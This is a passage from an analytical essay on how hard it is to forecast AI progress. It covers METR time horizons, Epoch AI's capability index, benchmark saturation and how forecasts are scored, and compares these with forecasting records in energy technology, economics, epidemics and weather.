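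If the record had doubled every 210 days from GPT-5's time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, it would have reached 4.2 hours by the date Opus 4.6 came out. Doubling every 135 days would have brought it to 5.8 hours. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was about twice the second figure, though the comparison is approximate because METR changed its set of tasks.

The time horizon mostly covers software tasks, while the ECI combines many kinds of test, so a model that is unusually good at long software projects can beat the time-horizon trend without beating the ECI trend. Developers also have different strengths. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the ECI but only 164 on the software version, three points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

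The estimate for Opus 4.6 was also extremely uncertain. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. If we treat that figure as exact and measure growth from one model to the other, the bottom of the interval implies a doubling time of about 17 months and the top implies less than three weeks. We can't tell from a single result this uncertain whether the trend has changed.

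The long-run trend is more reliable than any one estimate. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts at the tasks would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. Raising every horizon by the same percentage would not change the doubling time.

A more basic objection is that no scale measures capability in natural units. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark data can show that one model is better than another, but maybe not how much better. If so, whether progress looks linear or accelerating depends partly on the choice of scale. For example, replacing each ECI score with a number that doubles every 5 ECI points would turn the ECI's straight line into an exponential curve.

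This is a good reason to distrust claims about the exact shape of a curve. It is a weaker reason to doubt that something changed in 2024, because stretching a scale smoothly can't create a sudden jump or a sharp bend. But with so few models, it is hard to tell a sharp bend from a gradual curve.

### AI-assisted research as a possible next break

AI itself could cause the next break in the trend. If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models could speed it up further, and forecasts extrapolated from past progress would be too low by a growing amount.

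The strongest evidence that this has begun is METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR is cautious about this estimate. Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

Fable 5.2's score is consistent with the estimate. The record rose by 11.5 points in the 153 days between Claude Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, which is about 27 points a year, or roughly double the trend. But this rate is again based on only two scores, and moving Fable 5's score to either end of its 90% interval changes the rate to 20 or 35 points a year. The rate between o1-mini and o1 looked similarly high in December 2024, but progress then settled at 14 points a year.

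METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Fable 5.2. METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers are easy to check, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. METR based this judgement partly on information from Anthropic, which could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, 2026) reported in October that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

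A month later Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). Something may have changed in those weeks, or he may have been using the term more loosely than the company's researchers.

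Both statements could also be accurate. Progress on an index can be steady even when the work behind it is not. Bogaart and colleagues report that additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. If slower growth in computing power would otherwise have slowed progress, help from AI could be keeping the trend line straight. An above-trend score, meanwhile, can come from a large investment unrelated to any help from AI.

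Whether this leads to a lasting break depends partly on how well AI can do research that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's newer tests. In one, models designed new ways of evaluating AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI writes code ten times as fast but can't choose a good research direction, people's judgement will limit the overall speed. However, fast, cheap experiments could make up for some bad choices by letting researchers try more ideas and discard the failures.

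People have previously expected a break from the trend too early. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt looked back on reasonably compelling arguments that progress would be very fast that year because of a large expansion of reinforcement learning. On that view, AI might have reached a time horizon of 8 hours by August, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. Progress had sped up, but without any very large jumps.

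The next few record-setting models should narrow down what happened in November. If Fable 5.2 was an unusually strong model on an unchanged trend, the record in May 2027 should be about 175, barely higher than today's. If there was a one-off jump and the old pace continues from the new level, it should be about 181. If the pace has doubled, it should be about 188.

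## Handling questions that cannot be scored cleanly

The three scenarios for May 2027 are only six or seven points apart, and Epoch AI's 90% interval for a single model, Claude Fable 5, was more than six points wide. A record of 178 would fit two of the scenarios equally well, and better forecasting wouldn't help because the uncertainty is in the score.

In a tournament record, noisy measurement looks just like bad forecasting. If the two kinds of error are independent and the measurement isn't biased:

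average squared gap = average squared forecast error + average squared measurement error

Noisier measurements can make forecasters look less accurate even if their skill hasn't changed. Suppose they typically miss the true time horizon of the best AI system by 0.8 doublings every year. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that METR's 95% intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, which corresponds to a typical measurement error of about 0.5 doublings. With that error, the forecasters will seem to miss by 0.95 doublings. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, which implies a typical error of about 0.9 doublings. The same forecasters will then seem to miss by 1.2 doublings, almost 30% more.

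An analyst can subtract the measurement error if the evaluator publishes an interval with each score, but fewer forecasts then turn out clearly right or wrong. The interval also covers only the errors that the evaluator knows how to estimate.

### Running out of hard tasks

METR's tasks were too easy to measure Opus 4.6 well. Planned Obsolescence reports that the model solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, though it solved only four of them reliably. For long tasks, METR also relies more often on guesses about how long a person would take.

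An invented example shows why this widens the interval. The longest tasks in a test take people 16 hours, and an AI's log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time the task length doubles. If the AI solves 70% of the 16-hour tasks, its 50% time horizon is about 43 hours, far longer than any task it has attempted. With 19 such tasks, the success rate will typically vary by about 10 points by chance. A rate of 60% would lower the estimated horizon to 26 hours, and 80% would raise it to 79. The estimate also depends on the steepness of the curve, since a 70% success rate would imply a horizon of 70 hours if the log-odds fell by 0.4 per doubling instead. The steepness hardly matters for a weaker AI whose success rate crosses 50% in the middle of the range, because there are tasks on both sides of the crossing.

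If the true time horizon at the end of 2026 is exactly 24 hours, Ajeya Cotra's median forecast, but METR measures it as imprecisely as it measured Opus 4.6's, the published number would still fall outside Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours about 45% of the time. That range had to cover Cotra's uncertainty about a year of AI progress, but measurement error alone could produce values across all of it.

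The interval also leaves out some choices in the analysis. The table applies METR's estimates of their effects, and one from ErnestScribbler, to the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizon | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a different reasonable curve | Up to 35% lower | As little as 7.8 hours |
| Leave out tasks that are public | 40% lower | 7.2 hours |
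| Correct for noise in the human times | About 30% lower, possibly 0% to 60% | 8.4 hours, possibly 4.8 to 12 |
| Count people's failed attempts | 28% to 47% higher | 15 to 18 hours |

These effects overlap, so they can't simply be added up. Fitting a different curve can also as much as double a recent model's 80% horizon. The LEAP panel forecast a horizon of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026. METR's May result for Anthropic's Mythos preview was just below that, at 3.1 hours, but a different curve might have put it as high as 6.2 hours. The choice of curve, which no panellist was thinking about, could therefore determine whether AI passed the forecast within weeks.

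#### What METR can still measure

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described even its expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, and in March none of the roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. About four-fifths of Cotra's forecast distribution was above 16 hours, the range in which measurements were unreliable according to the May notice.

According to Newsroom America, the November update from Kinniment and colleagues, which warned that capabilities were getting harder to measure, adds tasks far longer than the original ones and more open-ended tasks. This should help measure the longest time horizons, but METR may have to stop using hours as the unit. In a discussion of *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter lists cheaper methods, such as having AI judge a task's difficulty, and notes that many wouldn't produce a figure in human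 hours. METR might then be able to tell whether AI makes people ten times as productive, but not whether AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours.

Task length in hours may also stop being a good measure of ability. Planned Obsolescence points out that a one-hour debugging job is nearly impossible to divide among several people, while a month-long project usually divides quite well. An AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore handle much longer projects by delegating parts of them to copies of itself. Its measured horizon could rise sharply with little change in the underlying ability, and a forecaster who had judged that ability correctly would be wrong by a very large factor. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring how long a large team would take instead, but a question written in terms of one person's hours can't change units after it opens.

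#### Scoring a result that is off the scale

Noise makes AI look less predictable than it is, but annulling questions that nobody can measure makes it look more predictable. If a forecast is 24 hours and the true value is equally likely to be 12, 24 or 48, the forecast is unbiased when errors are measured in doublings. But if the test can't measure anything above 30 hours and organisers annul the question whenever the true value is higher, they remove every case in which AI outran the forecast. In the remaining cases, the forecast is half a doubling too high on average, and the errors are smaller on average than they would be across all cases.

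It is better to keep the question and resolve it as "above 16 hours". Forecasters then receive the log score for the total probability they placed above 16 hours. Cotra gave this a little under 80%, which would score about −0.25. But someone who expected 1,000 hours, and so was 99% sure of more than 16, would score −0.01 even if the true value was 24. The method keeps the surprises in the record but cannot distinguish a good forecast from one that was far too high. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026) describes the same loss from a safety perspective. People could once use a low score as evidence of what AI couldn't do, but a saturated test only gives a minimum for what it can do.

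A question can avoid some of the noise by asking how many times longer a new model's horizon will be than a named older model's on the same tasks, instead of asking for the horizon in hours. Much of METR's uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects both models. A METR researcher replying to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* says that differences between models are generally significant despite the wide intervals. ErnestScribbler's finding that the doubling time barely changes between analyses also supports this approach. The approach still fails once the newer model can do nearly all the tasks.

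### Tests that wear out

Most benchmarks eventually saturate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, says that tests intended to be challenging for years now saturate in months. Its example is Humanity's Last Exam, a test built to be hard for AI, where the best models gained 30 percentage points in a year. That gain is fast but isn't saturation, and the report says elsewhere that harder tests often stay useful for a few years. Epoch AI's estimate of one to three years seems safer.

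A benchmark can also stop being useful before scores get close to 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI said that SWE-bench Verified had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark. Some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, which raises scores, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, which lowers them. When scores fell short of AI Digest's median forecast for 2025, Epoch AI doubted that flawed questions were the reason. OpenAI's audit makes that explanation more plausible, but because the two faults affect scores in opposite directions, nobody can say how far off the forecast really was.

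Published error rates should also be read with care. Stanford HAI reports that the share of invalid questions ranges from 2% on a mathematics section of MMLU to 42% on GSM8K. But the axis of its chart is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that experts confirmed as faulty. If so, the 42% applies only to those 50 GSM8K questions, not to the whole test. A 42% error rate across the whole test would also be surprising, since GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K in 2023.

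Even a few bad questions can distort measurements of near-perfect performance. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) describes an extreme case in which 2% of a test's tasks are broken. No model could score above 98%, so every model's 99% time horizon would be measured as zero. Measuring that horizon properly would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR has in total.

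Private test sets protect against training on the answers. About 85% of METR's tasks are private, but *How to game the METR plot* objects that their topics are public and that only 14 of them fell between one and four hours, the range that mattered in 2025. A company could improve its result by training on similar material, even by accident. Leaked questions make progress look faster than it is, and forecasts look too low. But secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the tasks, and comparing private with public results doesn't fully replace such a check, because a gap can have causes other than leaks. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40% without the public tasks, and METR traced the drop to high scores on RE-Bench that seem legitimate.

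Linked indexes such as Epoch AI's ECI address a different problem, the break in the record when one test replaces another. A forecaster can predict the index without knowing which benchmarks will exist next year. But the result depends on a statistical model that gives every benchmark the same S-shaped curve, apart from its position and steepness. If newer benchmarks don't follow that curve, the index may show a change in the pace of AI progress that didn't happen, and forecasters will be blamed for missing it.

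### Annulled questions and missing results

OpenAI's changes to its risk categories in 2025 show how much an annulment can alter a score. Depending on how AI Digest treated its persuasion and biological questions, the same forecasts produce quite different averages:

| Treatment of the two questions | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Annul both | 0.14 |
| Annul persuasion, resolve biology as Yes (the actual decision) | 0.26 |
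| Biology Yes, and suppose persuasion had resolved No | 0.23 |
| Biology Yes, and suppose persuasion had resolved Yes | 0.28 |

Always saying 50% scores 0.25, so the respondents look skilful in the first row and useless in the second.

Annulling questions probably makes AI progress look more predictable than it is, because companies rewrite their rules and evaluators abandon their tests when AI changes quickly. Organizers can guard against this by stating in advance how a question will be resolved if a category or data source disappears, and by publishing annulled forecasts with the best and worst scores they could have received. The resolution rule will sometimes force an answer that seems silly, and the range between the best and worst scores can be too wide to support any conclusion.

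Other questions resolve easily but on an incomplete record, as the RE-Bench question for 2025 did. METR warns readers not to treat its time horizons as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a time horizon. An evaluation involves around 1,000 runs and usually takes at least one or two weeks, so a model released just before Christmas may miss a year-end deadline.

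METR also publishes a horizon only once the model is public. If a company withholds its best model for six months, the record will be six months behind what AI can do. Missing tests and unreleased models both lower the official result, so forecasts that were too low look better than they should. When a delayed result appears, it looks like a sudden jump, and forecasters seem to have missed something that happened long before.

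Question writers can allow a few extra months for results on models released before the deadline, or pay for a test of the leading models. The first option delays every score, and the second is expensive. Neither helps with models that outsiders aren't allowed to test.

Companies also control much of the evidence about what happens inside them. Anthropic described its redactions to METR's November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That may be a good reason, but anyone who forecast how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research would have to accept a number based on evidence they can't see. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Naam considers this inadequate and calls Anthropic's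 conduct irresponsible, noting that OpenAI has published much more detailed internal data.

The direction of this bias is hard to guess. Companies like to advertise good results, and Stanford HAI notes that models sometimes do worse in independent tests than their developers reported. But companies may prefer to hide high scores on tests of dangerous skills, and many forecasters expected them to do so with Cybench.

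The choice of source can affect how a question resolves even when everyone agrees on the facts. The AI Index charts scores as a percentage of human performance and puts SWE-bench Verified at close to 100% for 2025. AI Digest resolved its question about the same benchmark and year at 80.9%.

### When later panellists decide the answer

Some outcomes have no data source. LEAP's organisers handle these by asking the panel itself, and one such question led them to make a mistake in reporting the results.

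LEAP panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then estimated what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030 as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The average expert's estimate was 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported these figures as the chances that each scenario would happen.

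Readers raised two objections in November 2025. One was that a scenario can be the closest of three without happening, so the institute needed to say "best matches". The more serious one was that respondents had forecast a share of votes, which isn't a probability. Two experts might both answer 23% for different reasons. One is sure that progress will be mixed and that about a quarter of the panel will call it rapid. The other thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will call it rapid, and that otherwise nobody will. The first expert gives almost no chance to a majority for "rapid", while the second gives 23%, and no later calculation can separate their answers.

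The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording. It now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. This fixes the description, but the forecasts still can't be scored as probabilities of rapid progress.

Panelists who expected slow progress may be more inclined to describe the same world as slow, so the panel's forecasts and its verdict can share a bias that would make the forecasts look more accurate than they are. The panel's membership may also change before the vote, which is due two years after the last monthly round the institute has planned.

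If forecasters gave the probability that more than half the panel will choose "rapid", their forecasts could be scored with the Brier rule. Outside judges with written criteria would reduce the shared bias. Both changes add work, and the judges would need to agree today on criteria for future conditions nobody has seen. Still, dropping such questions would limit forecasts to outcomes that somebody already measures.

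### Which questions people choose

Outcomes that are easy to count are not typical of what AI does. Naam argues that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut tasks over messy real work, and METR's own research supports this. In that research, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and their performance fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check. Cotra suspected the same of her ten tasks for 2026.

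The size of the difference is much harder to determine. Naam converted ECI scores into time horizons and got an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times the figure from inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the one from inside Google (about 9 minutes). When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41, so the choice of model can change the apparent error by a factor of four. The 26.7-hour figure is also an extrapolation, far above the 3 hours METR measured in May.

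Clear-cut tasks come with plenty of past data to extrapolate from. Epoch AI thinks AI Digest's respondents did worse on real-world effects than on benchmarks partly because they had less good data for them. A tournament made up mostly of benchmark questions will therefore tend to make AI look more predictable than its real-world effects are.

Asking about the same development in several ways helps to correct this. For example, a tournament could ask for the top ECI score and also whether any model meets the standard that Epoch AI set for its own employees. In Hong's trial, the top two models on the index both failed that standard, so a forecaster could easily have been right about the score and wrong about the standard. However, extra measures require money and forecasters' time, and closely related ones add little independent evidence.

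The mix of questions also changes every year, as writers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones. They have little choice, because tests hard enough to challenge much later AI systems have not been built yet, and *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast scores on them. But a new benchmark usually starts with very low scores and no trend to extrapolate, as FrontierMath did at the end of 2024. A tournament that keeps switching to such tests will make AI look less predictable even if forecasters are as good as ever.

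Organisers could separate the two effects by repeating part of each year's question set unchanged and comparing accuracy only on that part. The repeated questions would also get easier as models' scores approached the ceiling, so each would be useful for only a few years. Organisers would need to introduce each replacement while the best models still scored differently on the old test.

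## Comparing AI with other fields

Repeating some questions every year could show whether AI has become harder to forecast, but not whether it is harder to forecast than other subjects. Other fields have longer records, but their scores use different scales. Meteorologists can measure errors in degrees, while economists measure them in points of growth. Even two Brier scores can't be ranked if one set of questions had probabilities closer to 50%. The best comparisons keep the forecasters or the website the same and change only the subject.

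### The same forecasters on climate technology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked about climate change as well as AI. Participants underestimated AI on all four resolved test questions, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that they overestimated two green technologies in 2024:

| | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Result |
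|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Hydrogen cost 1.7 times what the superforecasters expected and 2.1 times what the experts expected. Air capture fell short of their forecasts by factors of 32 and 60, respectively. So people who were too cautious about AI were not cautious about technology in general. This is clearest for the superforecasters, because the domain experts on climate and on AI may have been different people.

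The air-capture error looks enormous partly because the industry was tiny. One plant capturing 0.31 million tonnes a year would have made the superforecasters right. The outcome of the 2022 MATH question also depended on a single model, which Google published on the last day.

The errors may have gone in opposite directions because a better AI model can set a record on the day it comes out, while a hydrogen plant needs land, money and years of construction. Open Philanthropy's tournament fits this explanation, because its crowd underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing hardware. But according to *Clean technology cost projections*, many recent forecasts of solar panel and battery costs have been too pessimistic, which this explanation doesn't account for.

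Hydrogen costs may be especially hard to forecast. *The structure of technological learning* examined electrolysers, the machines that split water to make hydrogen. Reasonable models gave very different cost forecasts even with the same learning rate, because they differed in other assumptions, such as whether experience in one region lowers costs in another.

### AI questions on Metaculus

Metaculus scores forecasts on AI and many other subjects by the same rules, though different people may answer each question. The crowd's average Brier score across all yes-or-no questions was about 0.126 in early 2023, compared with the 0.207 that Metaculus reported in May 2023 for its 64 AI questions. Always forecasting 50% would score 0.25, so the crowd's score was about 50% lower, and so better, across the whole site and 17% lower on AI questions.

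An outside analysis had reported a worse score on AI, 0.237, and called it close to chance. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only one of its several AI categories. Metaculus's weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with good records, scored 0.182 on the full set, a skill of 27%.

Slightly less predictable questions could explain the whole gap. A perfect forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.21 when the more likely answer has a 70% chance, and 0.13 when it has an 85% chance.

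*An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* partly supports this explanation. The crowd's average score was 0.2027, and a perfectly calibrated crowd making the same forecasts would be expected to score 0.2032. The forecasters therefore seem to have known how uncertain they were. But this comparison can't distinguish questions nobody could have answered from questions this crowd knew little about.

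The crowd did better on 88 numeric questions. Metaculus scored these by treating each forecast as many yes-or-no forecasts, one for every possible threshold, and averaging their Brier scores. The crowd averaged 0.096, compared with 0.172 for spreading probability evenly over the allowed range, which gives a skill of 44%. This baseline is easy to beat when the question's author has allowed a very wide range, so the 44% isn't comparable with the 17%.

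The weighted forecast did slightly worse than the crowd here, at 0.103. It pushes probabilities towards the extremes to correct for excessive caution. A Metaculus researcher found that on the worst numeric AI questions the crowd was already overconfident, so the correction made the forecasts worse.

These questions show that AI was a difficult subject to forecast on Metaculus by 2023. They all resolved before the first reasoning models came out, so they don't show whether it has become more difficult since.

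### Extrapolating the cost of a technology

*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) is the closest thing to a general test of technological forecasting. It starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Farmer and Lafond assume that the cost of any improving technology falls by a roughly steady percentage each year, apart from random shocks. Each shock changes the cost permanently, so the next year's change starts from the new level.

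Suppose a forecaster measures the average yearly change in the logarithm of the cost over the past m years, then extends it τ years into the future. The expected squared error is:

average squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock. The last bracket includes τ because shocks accumulate, and τ²/m because the forecaster has only estimated the trend, and any error in the slope repeats every year. The fraction in the middle accounts for K also being an estimate, and is close to 1 unless m is small.

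Solar panels cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. From 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated that the log cost fell by 0.10 a year with a typical shock of 0.15. The formula then gives a typical error of a factor of 1.2 after one year and 2.2 after 17. Real errors grow faster than this, because a year of unusually quick progress tends to lead into another one. With Farmer and Lafond's correction for that, the forecast looks like this:

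| Year | Median forecast per watt | Range with about a 68% chance of containing the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64 to $0.86 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 |
| 2030 | $0.15 | $0.05 to $0.42 |

The forecast gives only about a 5% chance that panels will cost more in 2030 than in 2013, but the size of the drop is uncertain, with the top of the 2030 range eight times the bottom.

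Farmer and Lafond tested the method by forecasting the costs of 53 technologies, from beer to DNA sequencing, as if from many dates in the past. They made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each using only the five yearly changes before its starting date. Errors grew with the forecast period much as the corrected formula predicts, although Farmer and Lafond had tuned the correction to these same errors. Several technologies had breaks in their trends, but these weren't large or common enough to make extrapolation useless.

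That is encouraging for people who extrapolate AI trends, but the test was easier than real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't clearly improved over the full record, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. A forecaster in the past wouldn't have known which technologies to drop.

By the same formula, if a break in the trend leaves forecasters with five years of usable history instead of 33, their typical error five years ahead is about 1.8 times as large, even if progress is no noisier than before. AI forecasters have been in this position since 2024.

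#### Are faster technologies harder to forecast?

Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies which improve faster are noisier. Their fitted line is:

typical yearly shock = 0.02 + 0.76 × yearly fall in log cost

A technology whose log cost falls by 0.1 a year should have a typical shock of about 0.10. If its log cost falls by 0.5 a year, the shock should be about 0.40, four times as large. Dividing the shock by the yearly fall converts it into years of progress, and the difference almost disappears. After a year, the slow technology is typically about 0.96 years ahead of or behind schedule, and the fast one about 0.80.

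So it is harder to forecast what level a faster technology will reach by a given date, but no harder to forecast when it will reach a given level, as in the earlier example of time horizons. This compares different technologies, but when a single technology speeds up, forecasters also have to deal with the change in its trend.

#### Experts against trend lines

Extrapolation has also done well compared with expert forecasts. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. The ranges from simple models contained the actual costs more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' median forecasts were closer. Experts also generally gave narrower ranges for 2030 than the models did. But every method underestimated progress in almost all the technologies.

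Some of those models use Wright's law, under which cost falls with total production instead of with time. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' errors usually have the same sign and a similar size, so when one misses badly the other probably does too. Agreement between them is therefore little reassurance that a forecast is right, and the same caution applies when several ways of extending the same AI trend agree.

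Experts may still be useful if organisers ask them about something they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much customisation those parts need. Analysts then use the record of similar technologies to convert the ratings into likely cost reductions. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs. An AI equivalent might ask researchers which improvements are still untried, as Steinhardt did in his successful forecast for MATH, and use a model to produce the final number.

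### Errors at turning points

Missing a sudden change of pace, the error that hurt AI forecasters most in 2022 and 2024, is well documented in economics. An, Jalles and Loungani (2018), in *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?*, examined growth forecasts for 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. Output fell in 153 of the 1,306 country-years. In April of the year before each recession, the average private-sector forecast predicted only five of the 153. In October of the recession year, it still missed 35.

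Forecasters raised only eight false alarms in the other 1,153 country-years. Overall, they were right about whether a recession was coming 1,150 times out of 1,306. Someone who never predicted a recession would have been right 1,153 times.

This comparison is slightly unfair, because economists forecast a growth rate rather than just yes or no. A forecast of 0.5% for a country that usually grows by 3% is a useful warning. But in the April before a recession, the average forecast was for about 3% growth, which gave little warning.

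Forecasters missed booms as well. An and colleagues defined a boom as growth more than one standard deviation above a country's average. In December of a boom year, forecasts were still about 1.5 points too low. Economists seem to keep their forecasts too close to normal growth whichever way the economy moves, and they revise them in small steps in the same direction. Lifland's median date for AGI moved in the same way between 2021 and April 2025.

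The study doesn't establish why forecasters missed recessions. Data arrive late, and some economic models may be unable to produce large swings. Being wrong alone may also hurt a forecaster's reputation more than being right alone helps it. Forecasts from the International Monetary Fund were almost identical to private ones and missed nearly as many recessions, so agreement between the two was not a reliable sign that no recession was coming.

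#### Epidemics

Epidemics are a closer match for AI in that both can grow exponentially. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up with a university laboratory, collected and combined forecasts from dozens of teams. In *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) scored 9.7 million forecasts of reported cases, made one to four weeks ahead. They compared these with a baseline forecast that cases would stay at the latest week's level.

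Only 7 of 22 teams beat that baseline for states, and 11 beat it for the whole country. The Hub's combined forecast beat it for both, but as cases grew in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves, its 95% intervals contained the actual number less than half the time. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the final set, the actual numbers were outside the 95% interval in most places, even for forecasts one week ahead.

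The pattern appears in more than one country and disease. *National and subnational short-term forecasting of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* reports that combined case forecasts failed to beat a similar baseline three and four weeks ahead. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports the same weakness during rapid changes in American flu admissions. It also notes that COVID-19 forecasts tended to be too low while numbers rose and too high while they fell.

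COVID-19 deaths were easier to predict than cases. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that the combined forecast of deaths was reliable and more accurate than any of the models it combined. Reported deaths come later than reported cases, so forecasters can use a rise in cases to anticipate a rise in deaths. Such a delay doesn't guarantee a good forecast, though. AI companies' revenue might also be expected to follow capabilities, but AI Digest's respondents predicted only 44% of the gain in revenue for 2025, a smaller share than on any of the five benchmarks.

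### Whether feedback improves accuracy

Weather forecasting is the best example of a field whose predictions have become more accurate. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, report that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was about as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005.

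Weather forecasters divide the atmosphere into a grid and use the laws of physics to calculate how each part will change. They have improved how they represent processes too small for the grid, such as clouds, and used satellite data to estimate the starting conditions more accurately. They have also begun running many slightly different versions of each forecast, because small errors at the start can grow into large ones. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the forecast is.

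Weather forecasts are scored every day, worldwide, which Bauer and colleagues consider a fundamental advantage over many other sciences. A meteorologist who changes a model can test the change against hundreds of days of weather in every part of the world. By contrast, AI Digest's survey for 2025 had 11 questions, and respondents had to wait a year for most of the answers.

Weather centres also compare their forecasts with a simple baseline, which records of AI forecasts usually lack. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) compares the European weather centre's six-day forecasts with "persistence", the assumption that conditions won't change. The forecasts' error recently reached its lowest level in both hemispheres. Persistence was doing worse in the north, so the forecasters' skill had clearly improved there, but it was doing slightly better in the south,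 where part of the gain probably came from easier weather.

Weather forecasts are still improving. In February 2025 the centre introduced a machine-learning model trained on past weather. Haiden and Chevallier report in *Forecast performance 2025* that it typically reduces errors by 5% to 15% compared with the physics-based model, although it is worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones. For rain and snow, the improvement provides half a day to a day of extra warning.

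Feedback has helped economists less. They receive a result for every country every year, but before the Great Recession they predicted none of 70 recessions by April of the previous year, and in the later period they predicted 5 of 83. If the five successes had been distributed at random among the 153 recessions, the chance of all five falling in the later period would have been about 4%. This hints at improvement, but many countries went into recession together, so the five may amount to only one or two independent successes.

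Feedback can also mislead when conditions keep changing. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (2026) describes how the COVID-19 Forecast Hub tried giving more weight to teams that had recently been accurate. This worked well for deaths, where the same teams tended to stay accurate, but less well for cases, where the best team changed from week to week. Anyone who chooses a forecaster of AI progress based on last year's results is assuming that accuracy will persist, as it tended to for deaths. The evidence so far is thin, and the Hypermind crowd's forecasts in its second year were better on MATH but worse on MMLU.

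### How accuracy falls with distance

The main evidence on long-range political forecasting comes from Tetlock. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that in an earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance as they forecast up to about five years ahead. In the geopolitical tournaments that followed, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Skilled forecasters can therefore make useful predictions considerably further ahead, at least within a year.

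Metaculus forecasts also become less accurate further from resolution. On questions about all subjects, the crowd's average Brier score was 0.112 a month before resolution and 0.145 a year before. On AI questions it was 0.205 a month before and 0.254 a year before, and the latter is no better than always forecasting 50%. The AI scores cover 40 questions at one month but only 13 at one year, so the decline in accuracy may partly reflect which questions stayed open for a year.

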